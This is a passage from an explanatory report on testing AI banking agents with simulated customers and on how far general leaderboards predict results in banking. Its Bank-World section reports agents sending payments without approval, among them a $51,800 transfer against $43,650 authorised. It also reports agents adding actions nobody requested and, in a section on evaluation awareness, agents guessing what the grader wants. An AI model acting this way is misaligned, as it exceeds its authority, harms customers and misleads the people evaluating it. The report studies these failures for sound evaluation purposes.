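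## Tests with simulated customers and simulated banks

Trying two assistants on a small group of real customers is a good test, but every mistake harms someone. A bank can find many of these mistakes earlier by testing the assistants on simulated customers with simulated accounts.

In the usual design, a language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who she is, what she wants and what she will reveal only if asked. The assistant under test talks to her, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read and change database records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with their correct final state.

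Suppose OakNorth tested an assistant for its fixed-term accounts this way. The simulated customer opened her account nine days ago and wants her money back, but she mentions the date only if the assistant asks. She is still within the 14-day window, so the correct end state is a cancelled account and a deposit returned without interest. The assistant fails if it politely refuses and leaves the account open, or if it cancels the account but pays interest. The program can check this without a human marker, so the bank can run hundreds of conversations overnight.

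### From a shop and an airline to a bank

Yao and colleagues used this design for τ-bench in 2024, with 115 tasks at the shop and 50 at the airline. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When it tried each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on only about a quarter of them. In 2025, τ²-bench added technical support for phone customers, where the simulated customer can also use tools. The third version, τ³-bench, made corrections to the older tasks in March 2026 and added banking tasks called τ-Banking.

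The older tasks had become fairly easy by then. The leading models routinely completed more than 80% of them, according to *τ-knowledge*, a page by Sierra, which created the benchmark and sells customer-service agents.

τ-Banking is harder mainly because the agent has to find the rules. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe an invented bank whose products and procedures fill 698 documents. An average task depends on about 19 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the page on waiving a fee cannot waive one. A real bank could remove this second difficulty by giving its assistant a fixed list of tools.

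In another way, the invented bank is easier than a real one. Language models wrote its documents from a structured table of products and rules, and people then edited them. Shi and colleagues chose this method partly to avoid accidental contradictions. A real bank's terms grow over years and contain mistakes, such as the OakNorth clause that refers readers to the wrong section.

### A customer who wants to close her card

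In one published task, the simulated customer, Yuki Nakamura, wants to close her Platinum Rewards credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under her private instructions, she must accept a fee waiver if the agent offers one, but must not ask for it, because she doesn't know that it is possible.

After confirming her identity, the agent has to find the bank's internal procedure for customers who want to leave. It must first check that she can close the account. She has no disputed transactions and no replacement card on the way, but she owes $75, which she agrees to pay from her checking account.

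The agent then checks whether the bank has a record of trying to keep her as a customer in the past year, which would rule out another offer. It finds nothing, asks why she wants to leave, and records the annual fee as her reason. The procedure allows a one-year waiver of the fee for anyone who has been a customer for at least two years. Her account is three years old, so the agent offers the waiver. She accepts, and the agent enters it with the correct expiry date.

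The reference solution takes 15 tool calls, seven of which only unlock tools that the agent has read about. An agent would fail if it closed the card as she asked, or if it waived the fee but left out the $75.

The reference group in this task is the bank, because its retention policy determines the correct outcome. A customer who had firmly decided to leave might call the same conversation obstructive.

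### Scores on τ-Banking

At launch, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting had the best first-try result, completing 25.5% of the 97 tasks. Sierra reports that it completed 9.3% of them, or nine tasks, in all four tries. Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% on a first try and 20.6%, or 20 tasks, in all four.

Other organisations have run the benchmark. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 as the baseline for a study of memory. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page at the start of December 2026.

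| Source | Model | First try | All four tries | How the agent searched the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, launch | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | Computer commands |
| Sierra, update | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | Its choice of keywords, similarity of meaning or computer commands |
| Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 11.5% | Keywords |
| Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not given | Not given |

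The scores have risen, but better models may not account for the whole increase. Sierra gave GPT-5.5 more ways to search than GPT-5.2 had in its best run, so some of the 12-point gain may come from the tools. Artificial Analysis does not describe its search setup beside the score, so readers of that page cannot tell how much of the further 14-point gain comes from better models.

The search method may affect reliability more than the first-try score. When GPT-5.2 searched by similarity of meaning instead of with computer commands, its first-try score hardly changed, at 24.7%, but the number of tasks it completed in all four tries rose from nine to 13. With so few tasks, that difference could be luck, and a bank choosing between the two methods would need to test them on more tasks.

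The order at the top of the Artificial Analysis page means very little for the same reason. Grok 4.6, in first place, scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3, in third, scored 50.5%, a difference of less than one task in 97. In the study by Tablan and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5 ran from 17.9% to 32.3%, even with four tries at each task.

Better search alone would not solve the problem, because the models of early 2026 often applied the rules wrongly even when they had the right ones. Shi and colleagues also gave each agent exactly the documents its task required. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, then completed 39.7% of tasks on the first try and 26.8% in all four tries. Giving the model the entire library worked less well than letting it search, with a best score of about 12%.

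A language model sorted the failed attempts by cause. The four causes that Shi and colleagues describe account for a little under half of the failures. The most common of the four, at about 23%, was poor searching combined with unjustified assumptions. For example, when one customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards. Another 14.5% of failures involved products whose terms affect one another.

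About 5% of the failures came from doing things in the wrong order. For example, the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so a customer who wants both may not get both if the agent handles her requests in the order she lists them. About 4% came from believing the customer too readily. In one task, the customer says that the bank has approved all her disputes, and many agents credited her account without checking. These failures are a small share but serious for a bank, because a fraudster would make the same claim.

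Sierra noticed that the stronger agents kept searching as the conversation changed, while the weaker ones searched once at the start. GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2, but worded them more precisely. Some models took the right actions but spoiled the result by adding one nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

The score also depends on whether the system remembers earlier attempts. Tablan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a memory and showed it the correct actions after each failure. It completed 26 of 97 tasks on the first try and 48 on the fourth, while the version without memory scored about the same each time. This is encouraging for requests that recur, but it doesn't show whether memory would help with new ones, because the agent was repeating the same tasks after seeing solutions to them. A bank that wants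 to measure consistency should clear the memory between tries.

### Fifty tasks at two invented banks

In τ-Banking the agent serves customers, while Rupawalla's Bank-World tests agents on work that bank staff would otherwise do, such as settling loans, splitting payments between partners and checking whether a customer may draw on a credit line. In 25 single-turn tasks, the agent gets one assignment and works alone. In the other 25, it assists a simulated manager called Marcus Tan, who supplies facts, changes his instructions and grants or refuses approval for payments.

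Four models attempted every task eight times, which makes 1,600 attempts. An attempt counts as a full pass only if it meets every scored requirement.

| Model | Single-turn, average | Single-turn, all eight tries | Multi-turn, average | Multi-turn, all eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
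| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

Gemini and Opus have similar single-turn averages, but Opus completed six of the 25 tasks on every try, while Gemini did so for none. The zero slightly understates Gemini's reliability, because Gemini passed six tasks on seven of eight tries. But a bank that gave Gemini those six tasks every day would still have to check all of them, because it could not predict which ones would fail.

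The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the single-turn average is 39.5% to 70% for Sol and 26.5% to 58% for Opus. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Rupawalla found clear support for only one difference in full passes, Sol's lead over Grok on single-turn tasks. On the multi-turn tasks, the four models could be equally good.

### Mistakes in moving money

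The records of individual attempts are more useful to a bank than the ranking. In one task the agent had to credit a merchant for two batches of returned payments and charge a processing fee for each. All four models repeatedly charged the fees twice, in a total of 27 of 32 attempts. They deducted the fees when calculating the credits, which came to $8,669.18 and $6,272.91, and then charged them again as separate items. In 23 of these attempts the merchant ended up $344.20 short. In the other four, all by Grok, the agent also overlooked an earlier refund, and the merchant received too much.

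Each step looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who read only the calculation or only the fee entries would probably approve what they saw. The mistake appears when someone adds up what the customer received.

Some wrong answers even have the right total. Another task divides $40,000 in cash among three business partners, one of whom is also owed $275 that has not arrived yet. Gemini left the $275 out of the calculation in all eight attempts, and Grok did so in seven. The payments still came to exactly $40,000, but one partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little. A check on the total would have passed all these attempts, but Rupawalla's grading caught them because it checked each partner's payment.

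Agents also stopped too early. They reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 single-turn attempts, but in 173 of those (30%) they did not complete the actions the decision required. A chatbot test that graded only the answer would have counted all 173 as successes. The rate was similar across models, from 26% for Sol to 38% for Grok. Three tasks account for 83 of the 173, so the problem is concentrated in certain kinds of work.

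The most worrying result is that agents made payments without approval. Rupawalla audited nine multi-turn tasks in which the agent needed approval for a specific action and amount. Agents went ahead in 255 attempts, and 41 of these (16%) breached the approval requirement: 17 by Gemini, 13 by Sol, 11 by Opus and none by Grok. In 31 of the 41, the agent had no approval at all. In one case, Gemini saw that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, although the approver had authorised only $43,650.

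The breaches vary in seriousness. Five of Sol's were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, and the lower amount was exactly what the customer needed to clear her loan. An auditor would still object, because the approval was for a specific sum, but nobody lost money. Grok had no approval breaches but also had some of the lowest completion rates, so a bank could not choose a model on either result alone.

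Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. The evidence supports this conclusion for these four models in workflows where an agent can move money by itself. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that only explains account terms.

A bank can reduce the danger by putting its checks where the records change. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared failed and successful attempts on τ-bench. Steps that changed a record made up 14% to 18% of all steps. But for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing step of this kind cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. The scoring partly guarantees this gap because it checks the final records, which a lookup cannot change.

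The remedy they tested has the agent ask the customer to confirm before each change, reminds it of the rules at that moment, and trims old material from the conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the success rate of the open model Qwen3-Thinking rose from 58.5% to 78.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on the airline tasks but lost about a point on the corrected shop tasks. All the confirmations came from simulated customers, who may read a summary more carefully than a real customer tapping "yes" on a phone.

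### When the answer key is wrong

A program that grades an agent by comparing records can give the wrong grade if the expected end state is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues checked every τ-bench task and found answer keys that broke the benchmark's own rules. The shop's policy lets a customer exchange an item only for a different version of it, but one key requires exchanging an item for itself. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, but one key requires paying $150 to a customer who wants to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

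The instructions to the simulated customer were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when she has two on file and the answer key accepts only one. Success on such a task depends partly on chance, which makes a careful agent look inconsistent.

The researchers corrected the keys, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions. The table shows the average of three runs.

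| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the errors were corrected. A firm that had used the original version to choose among these three models would have rejected the one that did best on the corrected version. Scores probably rose partly because clearer instructions made the tasks easier as well as fairer, but that would not explain why one model gained 34 points and another nine.

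Princeton University's leaderboard simply dropped the doubtful tasks. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* notes known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. The faults included wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and requests for dates already in the past. The highest accuracy on that page is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which has only the 26 tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept. Two years of published airline scores therefore understate what the models could do. They also distort measures of consistency, because an agent that correctly refuses the $150 every time is scored as failing every time.

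Even with correct answer keys, the tasks may not cover the rules that matter. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) examined the airline tasks in τ³-bench, which has fixed many of the old errors. It used two language models as judges to estimate how many of the airline's rules the tasks challenge by having a customer ask for something a rule forbids. One judge's estimate was 31% and the other's was 46%. Both are rough, since the judges were checked against only one human annotator, on 50 tasks from other benchmarks. A bank can do the same exercise by hand for its own product, listing each clause of the account terms beside the test cases that would expose an assistant that ignored it.

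τ-Banking had more checking from the start. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks confirmed each end state and worked through at least one valid solution, and the team inspected the agents' attempts again after the experiments. That makes gross errors less likely. But the τ-bench errors survived for more than a year in a widely used benchmark, so a low score on any new one deserves some suspicion until outsiders have read the tasks.

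### Leaked tasks and private tasks

Publishing a test's tasks lets outsiders find errors, but it also lets the answers reach the systems being tested. On 8 December 2025, Princeton removed a group of results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard for this reason. The agent received worked examples before it started, which is common practice, but the file of examples contained tasks from the test. The fault was in the software around the model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it. A bank can make the same mistake if it tests its assistant on the same customer conversations it used as examples in the assistant's instructions.

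Rupawalla keeps the Bank-World tasks, grading programs and full records of the attempts private to prevent leaks. This also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in the answer key, whereas outsiders found the errors in τ-bench by reading its tasks. Rupawalla reviewed all 50 tasks, confirmed that each has a solution that earns full marks under its own grading, and introduced 141 deliberate changes, such as a payment that was wrong by one cent. Most of these triggered a failure, as they should. The checking was careful, but Rupawalla also built the test, and some of the models under test helped to develop the tasks.

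The checks also show that full passes in Bank-World are safer to compare than average marks. An agent that did nothing could never get a full pass, but on five multi-turn tasks the scoring formula would in principle give it partial credit, up to 90% in one case. The model judges also worked from shortened records in 780 of 800 attempts at the multi-turn tasks, and Rupawalla could not establish whether the missing material would have changed any verdicts. When Claude Opus graded 32 of these attempts a second time, two switched between a full pass and a failure.

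A bank can get most of both advantages in its own tests by keeping the tasks from the people who build the assistant and having a team that did not write the tasks solve a sample by hand. If experienced staff cannot reach the end state in the answer key, the key is probably wrong.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has the most direct evidence on how realistic simulated customers are. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent. The simulated customers varied less in their behaviour than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

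This difference could decide the result for the OakNorth customer. A simulated customer is likely to begin, "I opened a fixed-term account nine days ago and would like to cancel it." A real one may write, "need my money back asap", and the assistant has to ask when she opened the account. An assistant that never asks would pass the simulated test but fail the real customer. A bank can prevent some of this by instructing the simulator to hold facts back, as τ-Banking does with the fee waiver, but whoever writes the instructions has to know which facts real customers leave out.

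Simulators also tended to give the agents higher ratings than people did, so a bank should not replace a satisfaction survey with ratings from simulated customers.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, likewise concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. The arguments for using them anyway are cost and control. No bank could hire people for 1,600 long conversations each time it changed a prompt, and people would not behave the same way with the old version and the new one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* accepts this and recommends keeping simulation for quick, repeatable comparisons and testing any claim about real users on real users.

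A simulator can also fail to follow its own instructions. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise read 194 τ-Banking conversations, and they found errors serious enough to prevent success in four of them. This 2% error rate compounds when a task must succeed every time. If such errors occurred at random, a perfect agent would succeed four times out of four on about 92% of tasks. The error rate also doesn't measure realism, since a simulator can follow its script exactly and still not talk like a real customer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack the slang, bad grammar and varied knowledge of real ones.

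The agent's final score is a poor way to detect such failures by the simulated customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the customer separately, by how well it follows its instructions, and finds that the customer's most common kind of failure hardly shows in the agent's results.

In one Bank-World example, a customer has sold a truck, and $10,105.91 remains after the agent repays the truck loan and pays the interest due on a credit line. The customer wants to keep some of it for payroll and use the rest to reduce the credit line, but the agent has to ask Marcus for the payroll figure. In one attempt, Grok noted that nobody had given a figure but put the whole sum in the customer's everyday account anyway. Marcus should have left that decision to the customer, but he told the agent to leave the money there. The attempt still failed because the grading required the customer's instruction before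 the payment, but a more lenient grader could have taken Marcus's reply as consent.

Grok 4.7 played the manager, Marcus, in every multi-turn attempt and was also one of the four models under test. Rupawalla replayed 15 scripted exchanges with GPT-6.1 Sol as Marcus, and both models gave the right information and approvals. That is reassuring about the script, but Grok may still have had an easier time in the test because Marcus wrote the way it does. A bank can use a model from another company to play the customer, much as it would choose an outside model as the judge.

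### Agents that guess at the grading

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In the Bank-World trial run, Gemini split a $204 credit into two payments because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one". The customer received the right amount, so the guess did no harm. But neither the customer's instructions nor the bank's policy called for two payments, and a different guess could have led the agent to do something worse.

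In another early run, an agent wrote that an old email in the file was "likely planted" and that the task might be a trap. Real banks' files contain many outdated emails. An agent that ignores one because it looks like a trick might act on a similar one in live service, where nothing suggests a trick.

Rupawalla removed the stale instruction and the most obvious signs of an artificial setting, then ran further trials. The agent speculated about the evaluator in both successful and failed attempts at one of the tasks, so a bank cannot detect this from scores. Someone has to search the agent's recorded reasoning, where the provider makes it available.

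## Comparisons of general rankings with results in a domain

Testing a model with simulated customers is cheaper than testing it with real ones, but a bank still has to write the tasks, check the answer keys and repeat the work whenever its terms change. It could instead buy the top model on a general leaderboard, which would take a few minutes. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the top model is the best one for the job, or at least good enough.

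### Six models in four domains

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested this on a small scale. Its tool, also called CoEval, ranks models for a domain when the buyer has only a short description of it. A language model writes the test questions, the candidates answer them, and model judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the answers. In one experiment, six models each answered 25 questions in clinical reasoning, code explanation, legal analysis and mathematical word problems.

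GPT-4o mini ranked first in clinical reasoning and code explanation, Gemini Flash in legal analysis, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in mathematics. Gemini Flash had the best average across the four domains, so a buyer who chose by the average would have picked the best model for only one of them.

This result was less bad than it sounds, because Gemini Flash came second in clinical reasoning and mathematics and third in code explanation. But a quarter of its average came from the buyer's domain, which a public leaderboard may not cover. It would be fairer to rank the models by their average position in the other three domains and then check how the leader did in the buyer's domain.

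| Buyer's domain | Leader in the other three domains | Leader's position in the buyer's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | Gemini Flash | 2nd of 6 |
| Code explanation | Gemini Flash | 3rd of 6 |
| Legal analysis | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini (tied) | 1st and 2nd of 6 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o mini | 5th of 6 |

By this test, a buyer who needed a model for mathematics would have chosen badly.

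A model's rank doesn't show whether it is good enough, or how much worse it is than the top model. When Apartsin and Aperstein compared three models on 40 questions per domain, the top two scores were close in clinical reasoning (0.873 and 0.864) but far apart in legal analysis (0.98 and 0.74).

The experiment is weak evidence about today's models. All six models it tested were old or small, and 25 questions is a small sample. When the researchers resampled the questions, GPT-4o mini kept its first place in code explanation only 60% of the time. No human marked the answers. The 1,800 scores work out at three per answer, so each judge must have marked the model from its own company, and every winner came from one of those three companies. In related tests, bias towards a judge's own company changed scores by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could still change the winner when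 scores are close.

### Whether a ranking holds on new tasks

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging leaderboards by their predictive validity. This is the correlation between the order of the systems on the published tasks and their order on tasks outside the leaderboard. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

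where n is the number of systems. Suppose a bank tests five models on savings questions and then on card disputes. If the top two swap places, and so do the bottom two, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. That is a strong correlation, yet the best model for savings is not the best one for disputes.

Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments and rely mainly on results from a competition in which 149 teams entered AI agents for operating and maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again in a hidden evaluation. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution track. The 95% confidence interval for the execution track runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive. In the planning track, average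 scores were also 11.3 points lower in the hidden evaluation, which is consistent with teams having tuned their agents to the public tasks.

The competition shows that a ranking can shift even when the kind of work stays the same. On how rankings differ between benchmarks, Patel and colleagues cite Exgentic, which analysed agents on six very different benchmarks and found rank correlations between benchmarks of 0.32 to 0.85. If these are Spearman correlations and the scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.32 put a random pair of agents in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.85, the figure is about 83%.

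Patel and colleagues also want leaderboards to penalise unstable systems:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across new settings − γ × spread of results across tasks

The formula is untested and its weights α, β and γ have not been chosen, so a bank can't use it yet. The plain correlation is more useful for now, because a bank that has tested several models on one product can use it to check whether they rank in the same order on another before assuming that one test covers both.

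### A banking test beside a general index

The closest comparison for a bank is between τ-Banking and the Intelligence Index, a general leaderboard that Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The comparison is fair only for models tested on both. τ-Banking made up 5% of the index until early September 2026, so models ranked then should have a banking result. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version combines nine other tests, so a newer model can reach the top without being tested on τ-Banking. The table therefore uses the September version of the index, which had just dropped τ-Banking.

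| Model | General index, September 2026 | τ-Banking, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 (joint first) | Outside the top three |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (joint first) | Outside the top three |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 (fifth) | 50.5% (third) |
| Grok 4.6 | Outside the top six | 50.7% (second) |

Qwen3.8 Max came first on τ-Banking, but the September announcement gives no general index score under that name. A buyer who chose either leader of the general index would have missed the best models on the banking test. With 97 tasks, a gap of several points could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much worse the buyer's choice would have been.

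The best model failed nearly half the tasks, so a high rank on either list would not justify letting a model do this work unsupervised.

### One change with opposite effects

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) at the software company EPAM Systems ask what a firm should do after it has used leaderboards to draw up a shortlist of models. They test models inside small but complete applications: one that moves code from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL, a chatbot that answers from documentation, and an agent that handles office support requests.

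Each application has its own data, grading program and list of measurable properties. For example, the chatbot's tests measure citations, while the support agent's tests check whether anything changed in the office systems. The researchers fix the test plan before each run and do not compare results from different conditions. They also run an agent that does nothing, to check whether the grading would give it credit.

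The results depended heavily on the application. One rewrite of the instructions raised accuracy at recognising what users wanted by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in another and made no difference in a third. The same change could therefore improve a bank's savings assistant but make its mortgage assistant worse.

Applications also reported more success than they had achieved. Code can install without an error message and still do the wrong thing. When the researchers checked 216 pieces of database code against a real Oracle database, they could confirm only 108 as correct.

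The support agent's results depended more on the model than on the agent framework, the software around it. The average number of completed changes per run ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across models, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 across frameworks. Grynets and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and some comparisons rest on a single run.

In a study that Patel and colleagues summarise, the same Llama 4 model answered 50% to 68% of ten industrial scenarios correctly with a single document search, and about 90% when it could search in several steps. The multi-step system took around two minutes to answer, instead of 20 seconds or less. That may be fine for a maintenance engineer, but a bank customer in a chat window would probably give up. A leaderboard of models can't show which system to choose, because both used the same model.

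### What an average leaves out

A general ranking can mislead a buyer even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose model A is 12 points ahead of model B on coding and one point behind on each of nine other subjects. A's average is 0.3 points higher, so A ranks first, although B is better at nine of the ten subjects, including banking.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked how often something like this happens. The study covers ten public leaderboards for language, images, sound and other data, and compares up to 20 of the top models on each. For every pair, Oh applied three tests to the model with the better average:

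| Test | The better-ranked model passes if | Model A's result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the task-to-task variation in that lead | 0.07 |
| Consistency | It wins on more than 60% of tasks | 10% |
| Stability | Reversing the order would take the removal of more than 20% of tasks | 10% |

In more than half of the comparisons, the better-ranked model failed at least one test. The stability test is strict because it removes the tasks that most favour the winner. But the size test matters directly to a buyer, because a model whose lead is at the 0.2 threshold would win on a new task only about 58% of the time if its lead varies roughly normally between tasks.

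The same problem appears in the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, a test of work from 44 occupations. That test uses Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons of models' work. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 45 points lower would be expected to lose about 56% of comparisons. A firm that upgraded because of the index could have got worse results on that kind of work.

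The average also depends on which tests go into it. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice within days, which put Astra four points ahead and then six, though the models had not improved. Revisions to the index also lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 63 in August to 51 in September, so a bank can't compare a score in an old procurement file with one it looks up today.

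### Tests that are too easy or already familiar

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. It can then show that a model is competent, but not which model is best. In its September update, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it. Scores can also bunch together below the maximum. The 20 planning teams in the maintenance competition had only eight different public scores, so many teams were tied.

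Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. Apartsin and Aperstein deliberately produced an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. It then scored 100% on those questions, while the much larger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 74%.

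The experiment shows that contamination can completely reverse a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much contamination affects real leaderboards, and few companies would train on a test so crudely. The usual protection is to keep questions private. Tests with private questions or answers accounted for 45% of the Intelligence Index after the September changes.

### Selected entries and other people's votes

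A company that can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result will rank too high even if no version is better than the others. If the scores of ten equally good versions each have a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be 15 points above their true level. Readers of the leaderboard can't tell from the published score that nine other versions were tested.

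Companies can also adapt a model to a particular leaderboard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes research suggesting that such adaptation may partly explain models' positions on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote.

With votes, the choice of reference group matters again. Visitors to a voting site ask a question, compare two replies and pick the one they prefer. Grynets and colleagues accept that these votes are informative about the quality of open-ended chat, but point out that the votes can't show whether a model has moved a database correctly. A voter without an OakNorth account also can't tell which reply about early withdrawal is right, and may well prefer the friendlier one that promises the money. Even preferences collected within the domain can mislead, as they did with the referral assistant that Stoianov and colleagues tested.

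### Gaps smaller than the error

Leaderboards rank models even when the differences between neighbours are too small to be meaningful. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its model judges and updated τ-Banking. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. A month later, the joint leaders of the index were only two points ahead of the model in third place. A buyer has little reason to prefer one model to another because of a gap that a change of judge could close.

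Faulty questions add to the error, as they did in τ-bench. Stanford HAI cites a review of widely used benchmarks that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% of the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 42% of GSM8K.

Adding questions reduces random error but doesn't remove disagreement between subjects. Oh found that comparisons between models on MMLU were about as fragile with all 57 subjects as with seven.

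### How much general ability predicts

The argument for general leaderboards is that models need many of the same abilities in every domain. To answer the fixed-term question, a model must read carefully, follow instructions and do simple arithmetic, and a model that is poor at these will fail in any bank. If one general ability accounts for most of the difference between models, a broad test should predict results in a domain it doesn't cover.

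The evidence supports using general rankings to predict results in a domain when models differ greatly in ability. A small Llama model came last in all three domains where Apartsin and Aperstein compared it with GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Exgentic's correlations were all positive, and the highest was 0.85. GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first in the September index, also led a test of 657 business workflows in areas such as finance and customer support. It completed 41.6% of them without breaking a rule, compared with 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Claude Opus 5. The workflow test makes up 5% of the index, so this result is only partly independent evidence.

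General rankings are much less useful for choosing among the leading models. Oh found that comparisons on MMLU were most fragile among the ten best models and became more dependable as weaker models were added. The range of models compared also explains why studies can report very different correlations. A study that includes both tiny and very large models will find a strong correlation, since the tiny ones come last on everything. A bank's shortlist usually has three or four strong models, and a correlation calculated over a hundred models is weak evidence of how those few rank.

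Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same index score but completed very different shares of the workflows. A bank can reasonably use a general leaderboard to rule out models that are far behind, but it needs other evidence to choose among the rest.

### Reweighting public benchmarks for a bank

A bank could also keep the public scores and change how much each one counts. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes such a system, developed at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The system combines published scores for 288 models on 452 benchmarks and produces separate rankings for 38 areas of banking, such as payments, customer management, and regulations and compliance.

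Hudson argues for using public scores on practical grounds. Before a regulated bank can test a model on its own data, it has to check the supplier's security, agree terms for handling the data and set up access. It can't do that for every new model, so it needs an easier way to decide which ones are worth testing.

The system first assigns each benchmark to one or more of 41 work activities, which come from a US government catalogue of what people do in their jobs. A coding benchmark counts towards "Working with Computers", for example. Each benchmark then gets a weight:

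weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the ten best recent models are, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is higher when the newest models have been tested. All three run from 0 to 1, and a benchmark's weight is their product. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 separates the best models well but gets a weight of only 0.054. Saturated tests get almost no weight because their discrimination falls towards zero.

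The system then treats every benchmark as a set of matches between pairs of models, and the higher score wins. Each model starts with a rating of 1,500, which changes after every match:

change in rating = 32 × weight × (result − expected result)

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so a win earns 8 points on a benchmark with a weight of 0.5 and less than one point on the benchmark with a weight of 0.054. After 20 rounds, the system rescales the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The score for a banking area is normally the unweighted average of the scores for its work activities.

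This method avoids averaging percentages from tests of very different difficulty, but it ignores the size of a win. On a given benchmark, a model that beats another 90.1% to 90.0% gets the same credit as one that wins 90% to 50%, so even a difference well within the measurement error counts as a full win.

### What the reweighted scores cannot measure

Public benchmarks cover only 24 of the 41 work activities. Some of the other 17, such as operating vehicles, don't matter for a language model. But they also include resolving conflicts and negotiating, which a bank's assistant does when it tells a customer that her illness doesn't qualify her for early withdrawal.

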